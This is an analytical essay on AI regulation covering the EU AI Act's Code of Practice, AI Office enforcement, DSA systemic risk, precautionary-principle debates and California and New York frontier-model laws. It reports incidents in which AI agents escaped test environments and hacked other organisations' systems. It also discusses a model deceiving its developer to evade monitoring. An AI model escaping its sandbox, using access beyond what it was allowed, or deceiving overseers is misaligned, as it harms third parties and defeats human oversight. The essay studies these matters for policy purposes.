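Loss of control is the closest EU law comes to addressing existential risk. The Code connects it with, among other things, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

A signatory preparing a new model must already have defined tiers of measurable capability for cyberattacks, including at least one that the model has not reached. The lowest tier might be helping an amateur exploit a known flaw, and a higher one might be breaking into a well-defended company without human help. The signatory tests the model, usually with independent evaluators as well as its own staff. It then compares the results with its tiers, leaving a margin in case the tests underestimate the model's capabilities. If it finds the risk unacceptable,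 it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model. It explains all this in a report to the AI Office.

These acceptance criteria have the same weakness as the "acceptable" risk in hiring software, because the company sets them. This is like letting each bank choose its own capital requirement, with a supervisor who can only object afterwards. The arrangement has some merit while nobody knows the right thresholds, since the AI Office can compare developers' proposals. But a developer in a hurry to release a new model has an obvious reason to define its highest risk tier so that the model falls just short of it.

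OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have now signed. Companies that have not signed are still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

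Under Article 55, developers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only following the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. Hacker and colleagues are mistaken when they write that following the Code does so too. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still find it insufficient.

This leaves signatories with less certainty than they probably wanted, and the uncertainty may last. Marcelin reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models. Signing has another benefit, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

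### The AI Office's first four months

The largest fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can impose it on developers that break the main duties, give misleading answers or refuse access to a model. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those are not enough.

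The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September, the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies, a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

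By then, agents from several developers had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

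In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews article, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The Commission had announced no fine or recall by early December.

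The AI Act may not cover such incidents at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this question. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it does not fit an escape well.

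The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this because it expressly mentions risks that stem from development. Gianmarco Gori, a Brussels researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on this, because the Act, like a product law, is built around the moment when something goes on sale.

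The Commission's reading is more sensible for safety, because a model that can break into other companies is dangerous before anyone buys it. The Commission also has a second argument for some unreleased models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells. But a court may not accept a reading that leaves so little of Article 2's exclusion.

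It is also unclear which incidents companies must report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company's systems, looks around and leaves may cause none of these. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require one.

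Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts whether the Act required the report that OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that later ones may not be. The Code of Practice is clearer, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Lawmakers could add a similar rule to the Act. Regulators should want to know about an escape even if it does no damage, because the next one may cause some.

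The AI Office's other problem is its small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026)). That is about one for every company that received a request, though few of those companies make systemic-risk models. The unit can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The whistleblowers may prove more useful than the panel, because in several of these cases the regulator struggled to find out what had happened.

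Recalling a model is a limited threat because a developer can reply that it has already shut the model down and moved to another, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares. He would rather have regulators specify precautions in advance, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem.

### Systemic risk on online platforms

The DSA's systemic-risk duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The threshold depends on the number of users, however advanced the technology is, so a platform with 10 million users is not covered even if its recommendation algorithm is far better than that of a covered platform with 100 million.

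The DSA has no general definition of systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four groups of risks that a platform must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

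The platform must assess these risks every year, and also before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, such as changing how it recommends videos or checking users' ages. Each year it must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not require. The Commission can fine the platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum rate for general-purpose models.

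The public first saw the assessments in November 2024, more than a year after the platforms had made them, because platforms may wait for the audit before publishing. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in March 2025 and found that the companies wrote mostly about harmful posts by users and much less about their own design choices, such as recommendation systems that spread those posts. The companies also gave few figures that would let an outsider judge whether their countermeasures worked. The groups campaign for stricter enforcement, so they were not neutral, but anyone can check whether the assessments lack these figures.

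In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found similar faults in how Temu, an online marketplace, had assessed the risk of illegal products such as unsafe toys. Temu's assessment had relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. A company that pays for its own assessment can usually produce a long document without identifying its own problems.

This could also happen under the AI Act, since it too relies on developers to assess themselves. But they must at least test a particular model, which makes it harder to write the assessment in general terms.

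### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues argue that both laws define systemic risk too narrowly, and that the older DSA does it better. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread because institutions depend on each other. The AI Act instead looks for the danger in the capabilities of one model at a time. They propose four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

1. **A single model.** Many companies build on the same model, so one flaw reaches all of them. A biased model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
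2. **Several models.** Institutions use different models that learned from similar data, and the models fail together. In a falling market, for instance, they might all recommend selling. Agents from different developers might also interact in ways that nobody tested.
3. **A model and a platform.** The platform spreads what the model produces. Hacker and colleagues' main example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X.
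4. **A model and an institution.** A police force that uses biased predictions to decide where to patrol will make more arrests there, and may treat the arrests as proof that the predictions were right.

They say both laws overlook interactions between agents, large-scale discrimination, and large-scale hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They are most convincing about agents. Article 55 makes each developer responsible for its own model, and the DSA covers agents only where they affect a large platform, so no company has to test what happens when its agents interact with a competitor's.

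The EU's systemic-risk duties partly cover discrimination, so "overlook" is too strong. The DSA explicitly covers fundamental rights on large platforms. The Code of Practice leaves discrimination out of its four named risks, but signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four when enforcement began. The gap is clearest outside platforms, because the rules for high-risk systems apply to one program at a time, even when, for example, most employers use hiring programs built on the same model.

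The Grok case also supports the argument less than Hacker and colleagues suggest. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. So the DSA did reach this combination of model and platform, although the Commission opened the investigation only after the images had spread.

Hacker and colleagues make a stronger argument about the AI Act's reference to the EU market. A model that misleads voters may do great damage without affecting trade, so they would read "market" broadly enough to include the rights that EU law protects within it. That is a generous reading, and amending the Act's definition of systemic risk would be safer.

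### Whether a wider definition could be enforced

Hacker and colleagues report several versions of other scholars' objection that "systemic risk" is vague. One is that broad terms leave the real choices to negotiation between regulators and companies. Another is that a computer scientist, a lawyer and a sociologist can each identify different systemic risks in the same service, and the law gives no way to decide between them.

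Hacker and colleagues have a good partial answer, which is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rule on who has duties. Lawmakers could admit that small or old models can also cause systemic harm, but impose duties only above a clear threshold, such as an amount of computation or a company size, to spare small firms or save regulators' time. Developers would then know whether the law covered them, however broad the definition was.

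The vague concept of risk in the Digital Services Act (DSA) causes little trouble when the Commission checks whether a company has carried out a risk assessment, but a great deal when it judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. Two cases against TikTok illustrate this. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have completed before the launch, but TikTok had not produced one in time. By August it had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards. The other case began in February 2024 and concerned whether TikTok had done enough about the addictive design of its main app. The Commission took two years to reach a preliminary finding that it had not.

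At the second level, the problem is instead deciding whom to hold responsible. Suppose that five banks use agents from three developers, each agent passes its own tests, and all five banks sell the same bonds on the same morning. Everyone would agree that this was a systemic failure, but there is no obvious company to fine. A financial supervisor could limit how much trading the banks hand over to agents, or require them to test their agents together, but a duty on each developer to reduce "systemic risk" would not achieve either.

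A wider definition would therefore be most useful for collecting information. The AI Office could ask developers how many hospitals, banks or employers in each country depend on a model, and how often it gives false answers to a common set of questions. If 60 of a country's 100 hospitals used the same model to summarise patients' records, officials would know that one bad update could endanger patients in all 60. Officials could collect this information without first agreeing on what counts as systemic. Fines for causing a systemic risk would be harder to justify, because a developer accused of "large-scale hallucination" could reasonably ask how many errors the law allowed, and nobody could currently answer.

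## Whether law should act on unproven catastrophic threats

A developer can measure how well a model writes malicious code, and the AI Office can check the result. Nobody can run a similar test of whether AI will one day wipe out humanity or escape its control for good. Some lawyers conclude that governments should wait for better evidence. Others reply that the evidence might come too late to be of any use. (Statutes on "catastrophic risk" mostly sidestep the question by counting deaths or dollars.)

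### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle holds that governments may, or must, act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it. It emerged in environmental law in the 1980s, after governments had waited for proof of some hazards and found that the damage was irreversible.

How much the precautionary principle requires depends on its wording. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against "serious or irreversible damage". This is a weak version of the principle, because a government still needs some evidence of a threat and may consider the cost of dealing with it.

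The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect remain partly unproven. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once oversaw federal regulation at the White House, compares it with a weaker version of the precautionary principle. The strongest versions also reverse the burden of proof. Under these, an AI developer would have to show that its model was safe before releasing it, which nobody yet knows how to do for a very capable model.

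Sunstein's main complaint about the strong precautionary principle, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Suppose a government holds back a medical AI system for two years in case it is dangerous. If the system would have saved 10,000 lives a year, the delay threatens 20,000 lives, so the principle forbids the delay as well as the release.

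### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for cases where the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can assign a probability to it. In such cases, regulators may do best to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either win $100 or get shot. In the second, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of getting shot.

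Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, lose $10 million. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would ban it, which would be silly. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it does not mean giving up very large gains.

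AI meets the first condition better than the second. Its worst case may be extinction, but eliminating every such danger would mean losing what Sunstein calls extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His principle therefore supports a few weeks of safety testing much more easily than a permanent ban. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

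It is less clear how much evidence should trigger the principle. Gardiner would apply it only to realistic threats, but Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires some idea of its probability. Some threshold is necessary, because a society that paid to eliminate every imaginable catastrophe would have nothing left for known dangers. Past applications also give reason for caution. Gardiner thought maximin suited genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

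Officials who know roughly what a rule costs can work out how much it must reduce a risk to be justified. Suppose a testing rule costs $2 billion a year and guards against a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by at least one in 5,000. Officials need to judge only whether a reduction that large is plausible, even if they don't know the chance itself. This method is more useful for a very large accident than for extinction, because one can value humanity's future so highly that almost any rule passes.

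Precaution is better justified when it keeps a choice open. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) compares paying to avoid an irreversible loss to buying a financial option. Once a developer lets people download a model, it cannot take the copies back. If it first keeps the model on its own servers for six months, it loses some business but can still decide whether to allow downloads.

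Sunstein (2006) warns in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that politicians may also delay precautions without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. A politician who calls for more research may be right that it is needed, or may just want to leave the costs to someone else.

### The argument that states already have a duty

Sunstein was describing good policy, which a government is free to ignore. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk. Their argument has five steps:

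1. Precaution has spread from environmental treaties to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, so it is now a general principle of international law.
2. It can require states to act as well as allow them to. In 2011 an international tribunal held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
3. Many AI experts fear extinction, the most irreversible damage there could be. Their disagreement about its probability does not excuse delay.
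4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats", in the words of the UN Human Rights Committee. The threat may come from a private company and may cross a border.
5. States must therefore have laws to license and supervise dangerous AI development, as the European Court of Human Rights has required for other dangerous activities.

The fourth step relies on human rights treaties, which bind governments but not companies such as OpenAI or Google. A government can still violate the right to life by failing to control a company. Courts and committees hear complaints under human rights law, while it may be hard to find an international court with power to hear a claim based on precaution alone.

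Druzin and colleagues also cite Sunstein against critics who think AI's benefits outweigh speculative risks. They are right that he makes an exception for catastrophe. But they read him as asking only for the cheapest effective measures in such cases, whereas his 2024 essay recommends that regulators roughly compare costs and benefits before adopting maximin.

### Is precaution general international law?

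The first step is weak, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority in their own footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel on genetically modified products found no authoritative international ruling that precaution was a general or customary principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who strongly supports precaution in environmental law, wrote in 2007 that general international law confines it to the environment.

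The International Court of Justice has since addressed precaution in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court held that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires them to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate in protecting the environment. It listed precaution, along with equity and sustainable development, among the "guiding principles" for interpreting other rules, rather than among these customary duties.

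Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, reads the opinion more generously. She emphasises a later passage in which the Court said states should not "refrain from or delay" preventive action because of scientific uncertainty. That makes precaution part of the duty to prevent harm rather than a vague aspiration. But that duty protects the environment, and a misaligned AI system is not obviously an environmental problem. The opinion is also not binding, although Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that it carries weight as an authoritative interpretation.

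This weakens the first step of the argument more than its conclusion. If precaution guides the interpretation of other rules, Druzin and colleagues can still use it to interpret the right to life, but their argument then depends on a human rights court accepting that the threat is real enough.

### Would a court accept so uncertain a threat?

Climate change is a misleading precedent for legal action on unproven threats. The International Court of Justice called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", and it could rely on decades of assessments by the UN's climate panel. A court considering the risk of extinction by AI would mostly have the opinions of experts, who disagree about whether the danger exists.

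The human rights cases that Druzin and colleagues rely on also involved more tangible dangers. In one, methane exploded at a Turkish rubbish tip and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of exactly that. In another, a Romanian gold mine had already spilled cyanide. Their best example of a distant threat concerns islanders off Australia who faced rising seas. The UN Human Rights Committee was willing to look 10 to 15 years ahead, but in 2022 it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. (It did find violations of other rights.)

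A Swiss case from 1997 is closer to AI. People living near a nuclear power station wanted a court hearing on the renewal of its licence. The European Court of Human Rights held that they had no right to one because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a specific and imminent danger. Someone who fears a future AI system would find that even harder to show. In cases about police protection, the same court has asked whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people.

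Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life would be of little use if states could wait until the last minute to act. That is a good reason for courts to develop the law, but it does not prove that they have already done so. A narrower claim would have a better chance of succeeding. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a government still let anyone download it, a court could consider a specific danger and the government's failure to address it. The AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026 are better evidence for such a claim than a survey of experts.

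A complaint would also be hard to bring against the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but does not let individuals complain to the treaty's committee, and China has never ratified the treaty. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds both countries. But that does not provide a court that could hear the case.

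A successful complaint might not change much either. States have wide discretion over how to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately do not specify what the regulation should contain. A government could argue that almost any serious AI safety law fulfilled its duty.

Precaution is more immediately useful as a defence. If a country banned an AI product from abroad, the exporting country might challenge the ban under trade rules. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal body accepted that a government protecting health may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view from qualified and respected sources. Warnings about extinction from leading AI researchers could meet that test even if a human rights court found them too speculative to create a duty.

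### What the United States and China said

If governments believed they had a legal duty to keep AI under control, we might expect them to mention that duty when they discuss AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

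Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments recorded this in their written accounts.

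An unwritten promise can still bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France had said exactly what it would stop doing, whereas the words "joint guardrails" are too vague for anyone to tell whether either country had broken its promise.

### The case for relying on older law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should usually leave new technology alone. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it, with examples from the printing press to ChatGPT. He thinks the existing law of torts, contracts, property and crime already covers most of the harm, since fraud committed with a new technology is still fraud.

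He argues against special AI statutes partly because legislators have to guess how a technology will develop and may write the wrong answer into law. He also argues that large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and can afford lawyers to comply with them, so a law against big technology companies may end up protecting them from smaller rivals. Once the rules are in place, agencies find it slow and legally risky to update them.

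One of his case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" was so vague that prosecutors used it against people who misused computers they were allowed to use. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. An AI statute with a vague ban on "loss of control" could cause similar problems.

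Dickinson is most persuasive about harms that courts can repair afterwards. Even for those harms, older law is less ready than he suggests, because American judges are still arguing over whether a chatbot is a product. The problem is worse for extinction, since courts cannot gradually improve a rule about an event that happens once. His history also leaves out technologies that people feared too little. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had settled how those chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica, and few people now think they acted too soon.

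### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to reorganise around a new tool. That would give governments time to notice problems and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They therefore object to basing policy on experts' estimates of it. Sunstein also doubts that anyone can estimate such a probability, but he sees this as a reason for precaution, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason to prefer policies that would help whether or not the danger is real.

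Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a polite email requesting payment of an invoice. The request does not reveal whether the invoice is genuine, so better training will not reliably stop the fraud. But an email filter may detect that the sender is new, and the bank can delay the payment. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen such defences outside the model, hire technical staff, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents.

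They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands through licences or bans on downloading. If only three companies may build such models, a flaw in one company's model reaches a third of the market, and the companies become very powerful. Restrictions could therefore increase some of the risks their supporters fear.

The usual reply is that resilience only works if society survives the first disaster. Banks can learn from a wave of fraud, but extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Defenders may also have less time than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because even if hospitals and insurers adopt new software slowly, an AI developer can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training.

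Still, much of the resilience programme is also sensible precaution. Reports of near misses would help governments whether or not they expect a catastrophe. The main disagreement is over whether the state should be able to stop a release, which depends on how likely one thinks it is that the first serious failure would be impossible to recover from.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

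Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract from the people AI already harms. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and complained that such talk lets technology executives dominate the debate. Companies may indeed find it more comfortable to discuss superintelligence than to answer questions about their hiring software.

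Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the psychological part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

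Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms. In general, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. The study was preregistered and used a large sample, so it is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reading such headlines every day for years.

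The survey is also weak evidence about lawmakers. Respondents can worry about two things at once, but if a committee has ten hours for hearings on AI and spends six on extinction, it has only four left for hiring software and chatbots. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some subjects did displace others in this case, although the new priorities included crime and national security as well as loss of control.

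EU lawmakers have postponed the main rules on hiring software, mostly because technical standards were late, while the AI Office can already fine developers over their most capable models. Fear of extinction had no obvious part in the delay, so this timetable is weak evidence for the distraction claim. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to compare how legislatures and agencies spend their time and money before and after warnings of extinction, rather than rely on surveys of the public.

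### When smaller harms add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-proposed the four levels of systemic risk, argues that present harms can contribute to existential risk. The distraction debate assumes that the two are separate. In what she calls the decisive account, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe. In her accumulative account, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

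Her main scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. None of these would end civilisation alone. But after years of fake news and fraud, people may not believe an official warning about an attack on the power grid, and a government weakened by unemployment may be unable to restore order.

AI could raise the risk of a country's collapse by much more than it raises the risk of any single failure. Suppose a country collapses in a crisis only if its power supply, public communications and emergency government all fail. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. If AI raises each chance to 30 percent, the combined chance becomes 2.7 percent, 27 times as high. An agency that looked only at the power supply would see the risk of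 a power failure triple but miss the larger rise in the risk of collapse. The combined chance would be higher still if one failure made the others more likely.

On this account, much of the law on macro harms also reduces existential risk. Breaking up a concentrated market could remove a single point of failure, and a rule against deepfakes could help people trust a real emergency broadcast. But competition authorities, election officials and bank supervisors each see only part of the problem. Governments could ask one body to look for harms that are dangerous in combination, as they did for finance after 2008.

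Kasirzadeh's account is harder to test than a claim about one dangerous model, because a collapse would have many causes and AI might be a minor one. It could also let campaigners call almost any harm existential. One way to limit this is to ask whether a harm makes society less able to recover from the next shock. Using the same AI model for a power grid's main controls and its backup does this, but a biased hiring program, though unjust, probably does not.

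## Government oversight of frontier models in the United States

The federal government needs a statute to stop the release of a model it considers too dangerous, and Congress has not passed one for AI. California and New York have laws on frontier models, but these mostly require developers to disclose information. When the Trump administration wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress designed for goods and technical secrets going abroad.

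### Where an agency gets its power

A federal agency can do only what a statute allows. It can make a rule for a whole industry or give an order to one company. Before making a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the serious ones, which often takes more than a year. Companies can then ask a court to cancel the rule or order on the grounds that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or had no good reason for its decision.

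Courts can strike down an agency's rules on an undisputed danger if Congress has not authorized the agency to regulate it. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes under its powers over drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court accepted that tobacco was perhaps the country's greatest threat to public health, but held in 2000 that the agency had no authority over it. Congress did not grant that authority until 2009.

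Courts have since become less willing to accept an agency's own view of its powers. From 1984, under *Chevron* deference, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially a long-held one, and Congress can still leave a choice to an agency if it does so clearly.

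Federal powers over frontier models mostly depend on older statutes with ambiguous terms. For example, if a statute lets an agency control exports of "technology", the word might or might not cover a chatbot's answers. Before 2024, the agency would probably have won in court if both readings were reasonable. Now it has to persuade the court that its reading is the best one, which is a serious problem for AI policy. A new statute could avoid this problem by explicitly requiring an agency to set a threshold for dangerous models and keep it up to date.

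President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used an old statute, the Defense Production Act, to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. No court had ruled on whether this Korean War law on military supplies could be used that way when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What California and New York require

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. The changes, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act much closer to SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

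| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Training above 10^26 operations | The same, if the developer builds or runs the model at least partly in New York |
| Heavier duties for | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
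| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No |
| How the details can change | The legislature amends the law, with yearly advice from a state agency | A state agency makes rules |

The computation threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains a model above it has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but the main ones apply only to large developers. New York originally used computation to decide who counted as large, but has now adopted California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Revenue is easy to check, and the test spares small companies. But a start-up with $3 billion from investors and almost no revenue would escape the main duties,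 even if it had the most capable model in the world.

Both laws address catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as a chatbot encouraging 60 people to kill themselves over two years.

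California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish, "implement" and "comply with" a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do about that risk. A developer that breaks a safety commitment in its framework can therefore be in breach of state law. But the state does not decide what the developer must commit to, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one.

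In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It is hard to say who was right, and such ambiguity is a problem when the state enforces frameworks that companies write themselves.

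### Incidents and enforcement

A developer that discovered a serious incident at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027 would have to report it to New York by noon on Thursday and to California by 16 March. New York's 72-hour deadline may fall earlier, because the period can start when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Managers therefore cannot postpone the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion.

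Which incidents count matters more than the deadline. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, which contains SB 53's rules on whistleblowers, lists four kinds, and the reporting rules use nearly the same list:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and causes harm
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
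- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely (tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count)

California's reporting rules have much the same gap as the EU's. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company, harming computer systems. The rules' item on loss of control would not cover a purely digital break-in, because it requires a death or an injury. The item on deception might cover it, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and thereby increased the danger of a catastrophe.

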